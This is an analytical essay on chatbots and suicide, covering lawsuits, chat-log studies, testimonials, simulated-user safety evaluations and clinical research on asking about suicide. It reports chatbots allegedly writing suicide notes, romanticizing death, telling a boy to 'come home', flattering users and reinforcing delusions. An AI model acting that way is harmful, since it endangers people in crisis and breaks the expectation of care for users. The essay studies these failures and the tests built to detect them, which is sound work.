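Three earlier cases involved different kinds of writing.

| | Age | Writing with the chatbot | Did it point to help? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 14 | Role-play with a character | No, according to his mother | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| Adam Raine | 16 | A suicide note, according to his parents | More than 100 times, according to OpenAI | Joined with Gordon's case |
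| Sophie Rottenberg | 29 | A suicide note | Yes, including a crisis line | No lawsuit |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | A farewell based on a picture book | Once in the last long conversation | Joined with eleven other cases |

The fourth column isn't evidence that crisis lines don't help. All four people are in the table because they died, so anyone whom a crisis line saved would be missing from it.

Setzer used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges a character told him to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts. Those words are an ordinary invitation in a love story, but to a boy who has been thinking about death, they can mean what the homecoming poem means. The poem describes someone going home, whereas the character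 was asking him to go. In role-play, the user can also feel that refusing would disappoint the character. The company, meanwhile, has a defence that sounds reasonable, because the story may never have mentioned dying.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so a jury is unlikely to decide what effect the character's words had. The question of whether such words are protected speech remains open.

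Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, in September 2024, and died the following April. His parents allege that it offered to draft a suicide note for him and romanticized suicide, according to press reports relayed in *ChatGPT killed my son* (apicciano, 2025). According to Arshad's article, the chatbot helped write the note, which is a more serious allegation than offering to draft it. The parents also allege that it advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt.

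OpenAI responded in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. The company argued that a "full reading" of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

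The two sides count different things in the same conversations. According to the lawsuit, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. But a reply that urges him to call a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions are presumably in the 100 replies that OpenAI says urged him to seek help. OpenAI's count is no more informative on its own. A hundred good replies don't make up for an offer to write his suicide note, if the chatbot made one, and a boy who has seen the same advice a hundred times has probably stopped reading it. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question in OpenAI's favor either, because they make it more likely both that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT and that a bad reply would hurt him.

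Rottenberg's parents did not sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of conversation for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg, a health policy analyst who had moved in with her parents, used ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and puppy names, and also as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and listed steps including professional help, a safety plan and a crisis line. Later she asked it to write a note to her parents. ChatGPT refused more than once but eventually wrote the note. Reiley said it didn't sound like her daughter.

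The categories of "safe" and "unsafe" chatbot explain little about Rottenberg's case, because the same chatbot gave her standard advice, declined a dangerous request and then fulfilled it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to each request but not to the state of mind behind them. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, including when they had come that morning and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, who had no idea she was suicidal. A request for a suicide note is about as clear a sign of danger as a text conversation can contain, but when the chatbot refused, it treated the request only as something not to write.

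If the note did harm, it also did so differently from the lullaby, because it could do harm without making death attractive. It may have completed a task that stood between Reiley's daughter and an attempt, though she might have written one herself that night. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that "she might be alive today". Nobody can check that, but it is plausible because her daughter confided in almost no one else.

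### Nineteen people's chat logs

Lawsuits reveal a few hundred messages at a time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found some of these people through a survey and others through a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

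The researchers read samples of the logs, wrote 53 labels for what they saw, and later reduced these to 28. One label marks messages in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and another marks those in which the chatbot claims to understand the user as nobody else does. A Google language model then processed every message with the three before it and scored how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. Labels about harm were applied only if they scored at least nine. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, the model's labels matched the majority's choice 78% of the time.

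The researchers checked messages about suicide more strictly. The model had flagged 81 messages as suicidal, and two researchers read them all and kept 69. They then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next few messages.

| Chatbot's response | Share of suicidal messages |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

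A chatbot could do more than one of these, so the shares overlap. After users wrote about suicide, the chatbot's next replies neither discouraged it nor mentioned any help in more than four in ten cases. This result is more reliable than the other bad one, 9.9%, which is only about seven of 69 cases. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label most of the chatbot's replies, and two or three wrong labels would change the 9.9% considerably.

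Checking the 81 flagged messages removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed. Moore and colleagues note that people have many euphemisms for suicide. They also had to revise their instructions repeatedly so that the model would distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Gordon's remarks about quiet might not have qualified, and the adult's request for a poem almost certainly wouldn't have. The study therefore measures how chatbots respond to people who say plainly that they want to die, but provides little evidence about how they respond to people who express it through a story.

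It does suggest that much of what Gray describes also happened to other users. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and conversations containing such declarations continued for more than twice as long afterwards. The declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have made more of them.

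One of the nineteen participants began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This is an extreme case of what Voinea and colleagues call leaky fiction. They expect most users to know what they are playing with, and one exception can't overturn that claim, particularly since the researchers studying the nineteen left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Another participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

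Moore and colleagues think that acknowledging suicidal feelings can help, but that indulging fantasies about suicide may not, and might make things worse. They offer this as clinical judgement and can't test it, because their labels don't distinguish a poem from a plain reply.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specializes in helping suicidal people, collected accounts of chatbots helping people in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). The most relevant comes from an anonymous software engineer whose suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm to ring every three minutes and tried to survive until the next one. When she decided she couldn't go on, she showed ChatGPT her suicide note.

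The chatbot replied that the note was "beautifully written" and full of love, but also full of lies. It answered each of her reasons for dying with things she had told it in earlier conversations. Where she had written that she had failed her family, it replied that she was measuring herself by an impossible standard. She credits the chatbot with saving her life.

The engineer had written the note alone, so this isn't fully co-creation, but it otherwise closely resembles Gordon's case. The chatbot praised her writing and used intimate details it remembered, and she had confided in nobody else. These are largely the features that Gray's lawyers call defects. The chatbot used them to dispute the story in the engineer's case and to complete it in Gordon's. If both accounts are accurate, making chatbots colder and more forgetful would reduce both the danger and the help, and the automatic ending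 that Gray wants would have cut off the engineer's conversation when she shared her note.

A man wrote on Reddit that talking to ChatGPT had helped him put fragmented memories in order, forgive himself and stop thinking of himself as "morally broken", which sounds a lot like re-authoring. A woman whose partner had killed himself valued being able to say that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. In one study Freedenthal cites, 3% of participants reported that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide, though the researchers hadn't asked about suicide. In another, about 250 participants with a mental health diagnosis had confided in a general chatbot. Two-thirds of them said it had improved their well-being, 2.9% said it hadn't, and the rest were unsure or found it complicated.

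Freedenthal believes the people she has spoken to, but warns that their stories are anecdotes, and that one viral story of ChatGPT saving a man from a heart attack turned out to be a hoax written by ChatGPT. No one can know whether the engineer would have died that day without the chatbot, or whether Reiley's daughter would have lived. Most crises also pass, and people tend to credit whatever they were doing at the time.

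None of these people describes asking a chatbot for a text that portrayed death as beautiful and being glad to get it. The engineer's account is evidence for letting people bring such writing to a chatbot, but not for having the chatbot write more of it.

### Why these cases can't be added up

By December 2025, reporters and lawyers had linked 11 suicides to chatbots, by Freedenthal's count. Comparing that number with the testimonials can't show the effect of chatbots, because people enter the two groups in completely different ways. A death reaches court if the person left a record, somebody found it, and the family was willing to sue. Gordon told his family which conversation to read. Rottenberg's came to light months later, when a friend asked to see her laptop. Families who never look won't learn that such a conversation took place. Only survivors can write testimonials, so those accounts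 leave out anyone whom a chatbot comforted for a month before she died.

ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide after confiding in it, even if it has no effect on anyone. About 720,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2023. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at the global average rate, about 80,000 of them will do so each year, and many will have mentioned their troubles to it. Freedenthal makes a similar point about her own profession. Roughly one in ten Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before, and people don't conclude from this that therapy causes suicide.

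A transcript is more informative than timing alone because it shows what the chatbot wrote. A reply that praises someone's readiness to die is wrong whether or not it changed anything. But knowing the outcome affects how we read the rest of the conversation. Once we know that Gordon died, every mention of quiet looks like a warning. A reader on 9 October would have seen a man who had a sense of humour, had a therapist, and was talking about consciousness and rewriting a children's book. He had also compared himself to a boy who had killed himself, so some warning signs were visible at the time. Whiteside also knew the outcome when she read Rottenberg's log. A fairer test would be to give clinicians transcripts that stop at a certain date, some from people who died soon afterwards and some from people who didn't, and ask them to tell which were which.

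Moore and colleagues note that chat logs often don't cover a user's whole history with chatbots, and even a complete log leaves out what the user told a therapist or what happened at home. OpenAI is right that the Raine case calls for a full reading, but the company has as much reason to quote selectively as the family's lawyers do.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. We don't know how many people had conversations like Gordon's, including something like the lullaby, and are still alive. OpenAI could come closer than anyone else to answering this. It estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which NPR puts at more than 1.35 million people a week. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which nobody came to harm.

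OpenAI accidentally ran something like an experiment when it withdrew GPT-4o for a few days in August 2025. Several hundred thousand people were probably writing to ChatGPT about suicide at the time, and many of them switched models without choosing to. OpenAI could compare what they wrote that week with what they wrote before and after. The comparison would be imperfect, because some users were upset simply about losing Juniper or someone like her, and a few days is too short to learn much about deaths. But it would be the first comparison in which users hadn't chosen which group they were in.

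## Simulated tests of how chatbots handle these requests

Each person's conversation with a chatbot is different, so we can't tell from Gordon's transcript whether another model would have answered him better. To compare models, researchers use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person with a given history. They can test dozens of chatbots repeatedly with the same simulated user, without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply.

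### How Transluce ran its tests

The largest study of this kind came out in August 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them to be hard to judge. These users held more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about twenty messages each, with 77 variants of models that eight companies had released since May 2024.

Automated judges then scored every conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half, which Transluce identified as the project went on, are more exploratory and include helping with creative writing about suicide when the user may be suicidal.

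The tests are useful only if the simulated users write like real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to help with this, according to Axios' *AI safety gaps* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. It has also published the transcripts and the judges' scores, so readers can check whether they agree with a particular score.

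### Endorsement has almost disappeared, but the writing continues

Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations, and they guided users towards human support much more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models did worse overall, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

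In an older test, a researcher asked ChatGPT to follow up a social media post that glorified self-harm with something "more raw and graphic". ChatGPT answered "Absolutely" and wrote a poem, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

Less obvious requests still get through. Transluce found that recent models still help with creative writing even when details suggest that it may be about the user's own suicide. In a few remaining cases, they help a user prepare for death, usually by helping with farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce thinks that in all these failures the model treats the user's situation as a practical task. The psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR made much the same criticism of the chatbot that wrote her note.

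A model could easily make this mistake with the adult who asks for the homecoming poem. His request specifies a form, a speaker and a tone, so a good poem looks like a good answer. If he had written that he wanted to die, nearly any recent model would have stopped to talk about it.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, also came across the problem outside her tests. Axios reported that while she was working on the study, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. It included Claude's prediction of how Schwettmann might react. The fiction drew on the friend's real life, much like the adult's request for his own street and dog.

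### Why Transluce calls the writing a gray area

Clinicians agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal person to attempt suicide. The effect of writing that person a sad poem is much less clear, and none of the trials or media studies settles the question. Transluce therefore calls this kind of writing a gray area, and its rates are best read as how often models produce it, not as error rates.

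The rates also come from conversations with users in crisis. A model could reduce its rate to zero by refusing to write any fiction in which somebody dies, but it would then refuse the novelist too. To find out whether a model has become more discerning, we would need to give it the same request from the novelist and from the adult and compare its answers.

A list of warning signs doesn't settle the matter either. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology counted threatening suicide and talking or writing about death among the acute signs that call for immediate help. It put hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep in a less urgent group. By that list, the adult's request for a poem about the speaker's death is more alarming than his two weeks of insomnia. But writing about death means little as a sign without some idea of what is usual for the person, since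 a novelist may do it routinely.

Many replies in the gray area are hard to score as a whole. Axios reported that helpful and harmful behaviours increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the requested suicide-related story. Older systems were more likely to supply the story alone. Transluce's judges score each behaviour separately, so they can record both. Giving the whole reply one mark would require deciding which behaviour mattered more.

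Giving the poem with the advice is probably better than giving the poem alone, since some users will act on the advice. But the adult can copy the poem into a note on his phone without the advice, and he will reread the poem. Some users won't get the advice at all. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that other tests in October 2026 found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help.

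### The companies' own tests

Anthropic has published results from three kinds of tests of its Claude 4.5 models, which it has since replaced. None of the tests included the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's own app.

The simplest test gives the model a single invented message with no earlier conversation. The second is a full conversation in which the user gradually reveals more. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button, and had the new model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of which handled the conversation badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

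| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Whole conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look about equally safe in the first row, but the other two rows show that Opus 4.1 failed in nearly half of whole conversations and recovered from a bad start only about a third of the time. The adult's poem would be a test of the second or third kind, because by the time of the calmer draft the model has already written one version and presumably praised the idea.

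Anthropic also checked whether its models refused harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of these. Anthropic built another group of messages that were neither clearly risky nor clearly harmless, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress. The homecoming poem belongs to this group, for which Anthropic reported no score.

Another Anthropic test may be more relevant to the poem. It used the same method of continuing old conversations to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 16.5%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, but users sometimes found its pushback excessive. Anthropic thinks the scores reflect a trade-off between warmth and honesty. The old conversations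 weren't specifically about suicide, and Anthropic hadn't picked them for bad replies. Still, a model that compliments a man on twenty drafts of his own farewell may be being sycophantic at least as much as it is mishandling suicide risk, and the models were far worse at correcting sycophancy.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in the company's internal tests. This is OpenAI's best-known figure. It doesn't imply a similar improvement for suicide fiction, because a model can decline to confirm a delusional user's false claim, but the homecoming poem contains no claim to confirm.

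### Why scores fall in longer conversations

Scores fall partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages. If it did as well on each message in a conversation, and its mistakes were independent, it would get through ten messages without a mistake about 87% of the time, almost exactly its score for whole conversations.

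That match may be luck. Anthropic doesn't give the number of messages, and it holds whole conversations to a higher standard, which includes asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing. The same calculation predicts 75% for Opus 4.1, which scored 56%, so the number of chances to fail can't be the only reason its conversations went wrong.

A model may be swayed by its own earlier replies, or by the user. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist who co-founded the company Mpathic, says that a model trying to be helpful usually leans toward agreeing with the user, which is a problem when the user's goal could harm him. Mpathic tested six models on 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, which 50 licensed clinicians had designed. The models handled explicit risk fairly well but subtle signs badly, and Schlosser says the quality of their advice tends to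 decline as conversations get longer (as Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reported). Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on this problem, so it has a commercial interest in finding it.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes the same decline in simulated conversations between teenagers and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Safeguards weakened over time, and the chatbots went off topic and missed hints. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, which campaigns for children's safety, later tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and rated it an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas.

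But longer conversations make only some models worse. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models on the same increasingly delusional conversation, cut off at three lengths. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, apparently because the extra messages gave them more evidence that something was wrong. A long history can therefore act as a precedent for going along with the user or as a reason to stop, and models differ in which effect is stronger.

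### Warning signs among everyday tasks

The history in that experiment was hard to miss because nearly every message added to the delusion. The signs in the adult's two weeks of messages could be easier to miss. He may have mentioned being a burden while asking how to word an email, and mentioned giving away his winter coat while asking about postage.

To test this situation, Peart and colleagues worked with three experienced mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, the user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making dinner from pasta and an egg, and drops five hints that something is wrong. No hint amounts to a crisis alone, but together they should worry a careful reader.

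The researchers changed only where the hints appeared and kept the rest of the conversation the same. One version put all five in a single message at turn 21, and the other scattered them over the conversation. The support workers had decided in advance that in the milder scenarios the model should do the task and gently suggest support, and in the most serious ones it should put the task aside and talk about the danger. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations and compared the replies at turn 21 with these standards.

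| Models | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Both versions were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. The first four models seem to have responded mainly to the latest message, and when it contained only a fifth of the evidence, they almost always continued the task. The Claude models evidently made more use of earlier messages. Even Opus 5, the best of the six, fell short in 13% of the conversations where the evidence was scattered.

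The low scores may overstate the problem somewhat. A model that expressed concern at turn 12 but had returned to the pasta by turn 21 would presumably count as a failure, although a real user might have found its concern helpful. The hints also covered more than suicide, and none of the tasks was creative writing.

An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarized by Peart and colleagues, tested only suicide risk and found a similar pattern. Three assistants received the same user messages in three formats. They intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the messages arrived as one prompt, 50% when they arrived as a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each message arrived separately. The last format is roughly what happens when the adult writes to a model without memory in a new chat every night.

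Professionals miss scattered signs too. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. Many of these people had a history of self-harm or other well-known risk factors. Peart's test is less demanding than identifying everyone who will attempt suicide, which would be unreasonable to expect of a chatbot. It measures whether the model detects five hints that are all still in the conversation.

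The result matters more for the homecoming poem than any score on explicit statements. Altman's rule that an adult may get a fictional story about suicide works as intended only if the model can detect when the story may not be fictional. GPT-5.5 and three of its competitors would probably have treated the adult like the novelist, even with access to all of his messages.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

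The researchers wrote all of Peart's simulated user's messages in advance. That makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether the chatbot's replies would change what the user writes next. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) designed a test called SIM-VAIL to account for this, which they describe in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*.

In their view, warmth can do harm when it reinforces the pattern that sustains an illness, even if each reply would look kind on its own. For example, a depressed user might write that he is useless and would rather see nobody. The chatbot replies that his wish to withdraw is understandable. He feels that somebody has finally seen him, withdraws a little more, and tells the chatbot, which says this is understandable too.

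The researchers paired each of five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with each of six things a user might want from the conversation, which gave them 30 simulated users. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges. An automated judge rated every exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

Simulated users with one of the six aims wanted the chatbot to romanticize suffering or some other extreme state. They presented their distress as admirable or as part of who they were, and wanted the chatbot to agree. They and the users who wanted to depend on the chatbot emotionally received the most concerning replies. Depressed users with the romanticizing aim were especially likely to get such replies. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with romanticizing users than with most others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently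 protective and had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour overall. Newer models were generally safer, except for Grok.

This is the closest any of these tests comes to romanticizing, but the simulated users sought agreement, whereas the adult wants a text. Withholding agreement may be easier for a model than withholding a text, because it has to answer in its own voice when someone writes that his pain makes him special. In a poem, it can attribute the same thought to a speaker.

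Concerning behaviour tended to increase from one exchange to the next, gradually with depressed users and more steeply with manic or psychotic ones. The simulated users may have caused some of this increase, because the researchers had instructed them to pressure the chatbot. A person who is merely sad and wants to talk might not push as hard, and the conversation might not deteriorate as predictably.

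If the increase is real, a chatbot's early replies matter most. According to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health), early intervention reduced concerning behaviour for the next five exchanges. A chatbot that asked the adult who the speaker was before writing anything might therefore write better later drafts as well as a better first one.

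The researchers also found that reducing one risk could make another worse. Developers who train a model until it scores well on a single measure, such as never agreeing with a hopeless statement, may not notice the risks they have increased.

### When the distress appears inside a role-play

In a role-play, a model also has to consider that the distress a user expresses may belong to the character. In May 2026 Telos, a small evaluator, ran twelve leading models through the same harmful five-turn role-play ten times each. In the scenario, the user begins to show signs of real distress while still writing within the story.

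Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* reports that four models reliably broke character, five continued the story despite the warning signs, and three varied between runs. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 got perfect scores in all ten runs.

Running one scenario ten times shows how consistent a model is, but very little about how it would handle another story. The character who allegedly told Sewell Setzer to "come home" was in a romance, and a model that has learned to step out of an obviously harmful scene might still continue a romance like that one. A company that tried the scenario only once or twice before release could easily have passed the three inconsistent models.

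### How realistic the simulated users are

Transluce has done more than most to make its simulated users realistic, but it relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to find the relevant conversations. The model that searched the nineteen users' logs probably missed people who write about suicide in euphemisms or through fiction. If the companies' scans also missed such people, the simulated users will be too direct. Readers can't tell from the published patterns what the scans overlooked.

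Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT and his colleagues built more than 2,000 simulated scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases in which chatbots had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or similar condition. A co-author with a background in psychology reviewed a random sample by hand (*The chatbot delusion crisis*). Pataranutaporn considers the method a first step until better data and studies with people are available. All 18 cases went badly, so the scenarios may resemble Gordon's case fairly well but be of little help in understanding the engineer who showed ChatGPT her note.

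A simulated user also lacks the history that shaped some real conversations. Gordon had talked with Juniper for months, and it had kept memories of him, before they rewrote his picture book. Twenty messages can't recreate that. Transluce also could test GPT-4o only through the interface for software developers, because OpenAI no longer offers it in ChatGPT. For newer models, Transluce compared the developer interface with the consumer apps and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from the banners they display. This makes it less likely that testing through the developer interface makes those models look less safe than they are.

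Because these tests deliberately use difficult cases, their failure rates don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. The rates are more useful for comparing models that faced the same users. Even those comparisons soon go out of date, because companies replace their models every few months and can change how an existing one behaves without renaming it.

### Whether the judges agree with clinicians

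A million messages are too many for people to read, so the results also depend on the automated judges. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored their conversations with two different models, and the risk scores correlated at 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also tested the judge on conversations already known to be very risky or very safe. Given one of each, it would rank the risky one higher about 98% of the time.

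Two language models can give the same scores because they make the same mistakes, and extreme examples are the easiest to classify. A psychiatrist on the research team also checked the scores, which helps, though he had designed the test. The later journal version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), adds a validation study with a group of clinicians.

However, clinicians may not provide a firm standard. Jafari and colleagues, whose study Peart's paper describes, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four chatbots. Their ratings agreed poorly. Some put safety first, while others gave more weight to keeping the patient engaged or to the patient's culture. Each reply answered a single message, which should make it easier to judge than the eighth draft of a poem.

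A psychiatrist who puts safety first would presumably mark the homecoming poem as a failure. One who cares more about engagement might pass it if the chatbot also asked the adult about himself, because he is still talking. An automated judge will apply whichever view its instructions contain, very consistently, thousands of times. Labelling this behaviour exploratory, as Transluce did, is more honest than giving it a precise score against a standard that experts don't agree on.

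### What nobody measured

These tests used simulated users, so none measured an effect on a person, even if one of those users wrote that he felt worse. They can't show that the models with the best scores prevent more suicides, or that the poems in Transluce's transcripts would have hurt anybody.

Unlike simulated tests, surveys ask real people about their experiences. The charity Mental Health UK polled 2,000 British adults in late 2025, and 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. However, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Peart and colleagues point out how different these figures look from those companies publish. The answers are self-reported, so they may be inaccurate,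 and they cover every sort of conversation, from breathing exercises to farewell notes.

Tests could better measure real effects if companies followed up with consenting users after conversations like the simulated ones. Until then, a model that declines to write the homecoming poem will lower its rate of suicide-related writing, whether the adult then phones his sister or looks for another chatbot that will write it.

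## What refusing does: evidence from clinics, classrooms and chatbots

A chatbot that won't write the homecoming poem could return a blank reply, send a fixed message with a helpline number, decline and ask the adult how he has been sleeping, or write a different poem in which the speaker turns back at the door. People call all of these refusal, but they would affect him very differently.

Researchers have mostly studied refusals with invented users or old social media posts, which can't show how a refusal affects anyone. Clinical researchers have worked with real people on the related question of whether it is dangerous to bring up suicide at all.

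### Asking about suicide

Many people worry that mentioning suicide will put the idea into someone's head. In a 2015 survey of research ethics committee members, 65% were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk, according to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*.

The evidence doesn't support the fear that asking people about suicide or self-injury harms them. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had answered such questions with people who had not, and found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

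In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found a small fall in suicidal thoughts, 0.13 standard deviations across 18 studies, after people answered questions about suicide or saw other material about it. The fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The questions may not have caused it, because this is a before-and-after comparison and people who join a study when they feel especially bad tend to feel better later anyway. The comparison with people who hadn't answered such questions is a better test, and it suggests that asking does neither much harm nor much good on average.

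The best evidence on the teenager's case is Gould and colleagues' randomized trial of suicide screening in schools, which *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who didn't. Among students with depression, a substance problem or an earlier attempt, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those who didn't.

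A chatbot might ask a user about suicide more than once, perhaps at every new draft. Hennefield and colleagues asked 192 children aged 8 to 12 about suicide for a year, weekly if a child had a history of suicidal thoughts and monthly otherwise. Positive answers did not become significantly more common in either group, according to National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*. The lower-risk group came close to a significant rise, but only 1.6% of its questionnaires were positive. All the children were asked, so the study can't show how they would have felt without the questions.

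*Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* looked at the same issue in people with borderline personality disorder, and did have a comparison group. Some participants answered repeated questions about suicide over 14 days, while others answered questions about other painful experiences. The groups didn't differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* also found no sign that frequent questions made suicidal thoughts worse, but a small number of participants gave negative feedback about them.

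A chatbot can therefore ask the adult directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. Nor can a company justify refusing his poem by saying that any mention of suicide is dangerous.

But this doesn't mean the chatbot should write the poem. Unlike a question about suicide, the poem would give him an answer. Researchers who ask about suicide also usually plan what to do if someone says yes, while a chatbot may have only a phone number to offer. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* briefly mentions the nearest thing to a test of a text, a study in which words or images about self-injury did not appreciably change participants' desire to die. But those participants hadn't asked for the words, which weren't about their own street.

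### What writing teachers do

In April 2007, a student at Virginia Tech killed 32 people and himself. In the previous year he had written several pieces of fiction that troubled his teachers and classmates, according to an article republished by FIRE, an American free-speech advocacy group. That August, the university's English department issued a guide for its instructors, *Responding to Disturbing Creative Writing*.

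The department advises an instructor who is worried about a piece to start with an informal talk, unless the student seems threatening. Before asking about the student, the instructor asks what inspired the piece, what motivates the characters, and which published writers the student has in mind. If the student can't or won't discuss the piece in literary terms, or mentions something that suggests he needs help, the instructor encourages him to see a counsellor. She can offer to phone for the appointment and find out at a later class whether he went.

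If the instructor is still worried, she consults the director of the writing programme, and they may speak to other teachers who know the student. The department involves the wider university only if someone feels strongly that the student may be a danger to himself or others. The department never tells instructors to forbid the subject.

It would be useful for a chatbot to ask one of the department's questions, which is whether the text shows a "literary sensibility" that judges what the characters think and do, and, if not, whether the student is willing to add one. The novelist's speaker believes in the homecoming completely, so her poem might not show this sensibility, but she could explain that the speaker's daughter finds the poem two chapters later and is furious. A chatbot could ask the adult whether anyone in the house should call after his speaker, and it might learn more from his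 answer than from the poem.

A desperate person who writes well could also talk about imagery for an hour, so an instructor can't rely on the conversation alone. The department acknowledges that "it is impossible to predict behavior on the basis of writing alone".

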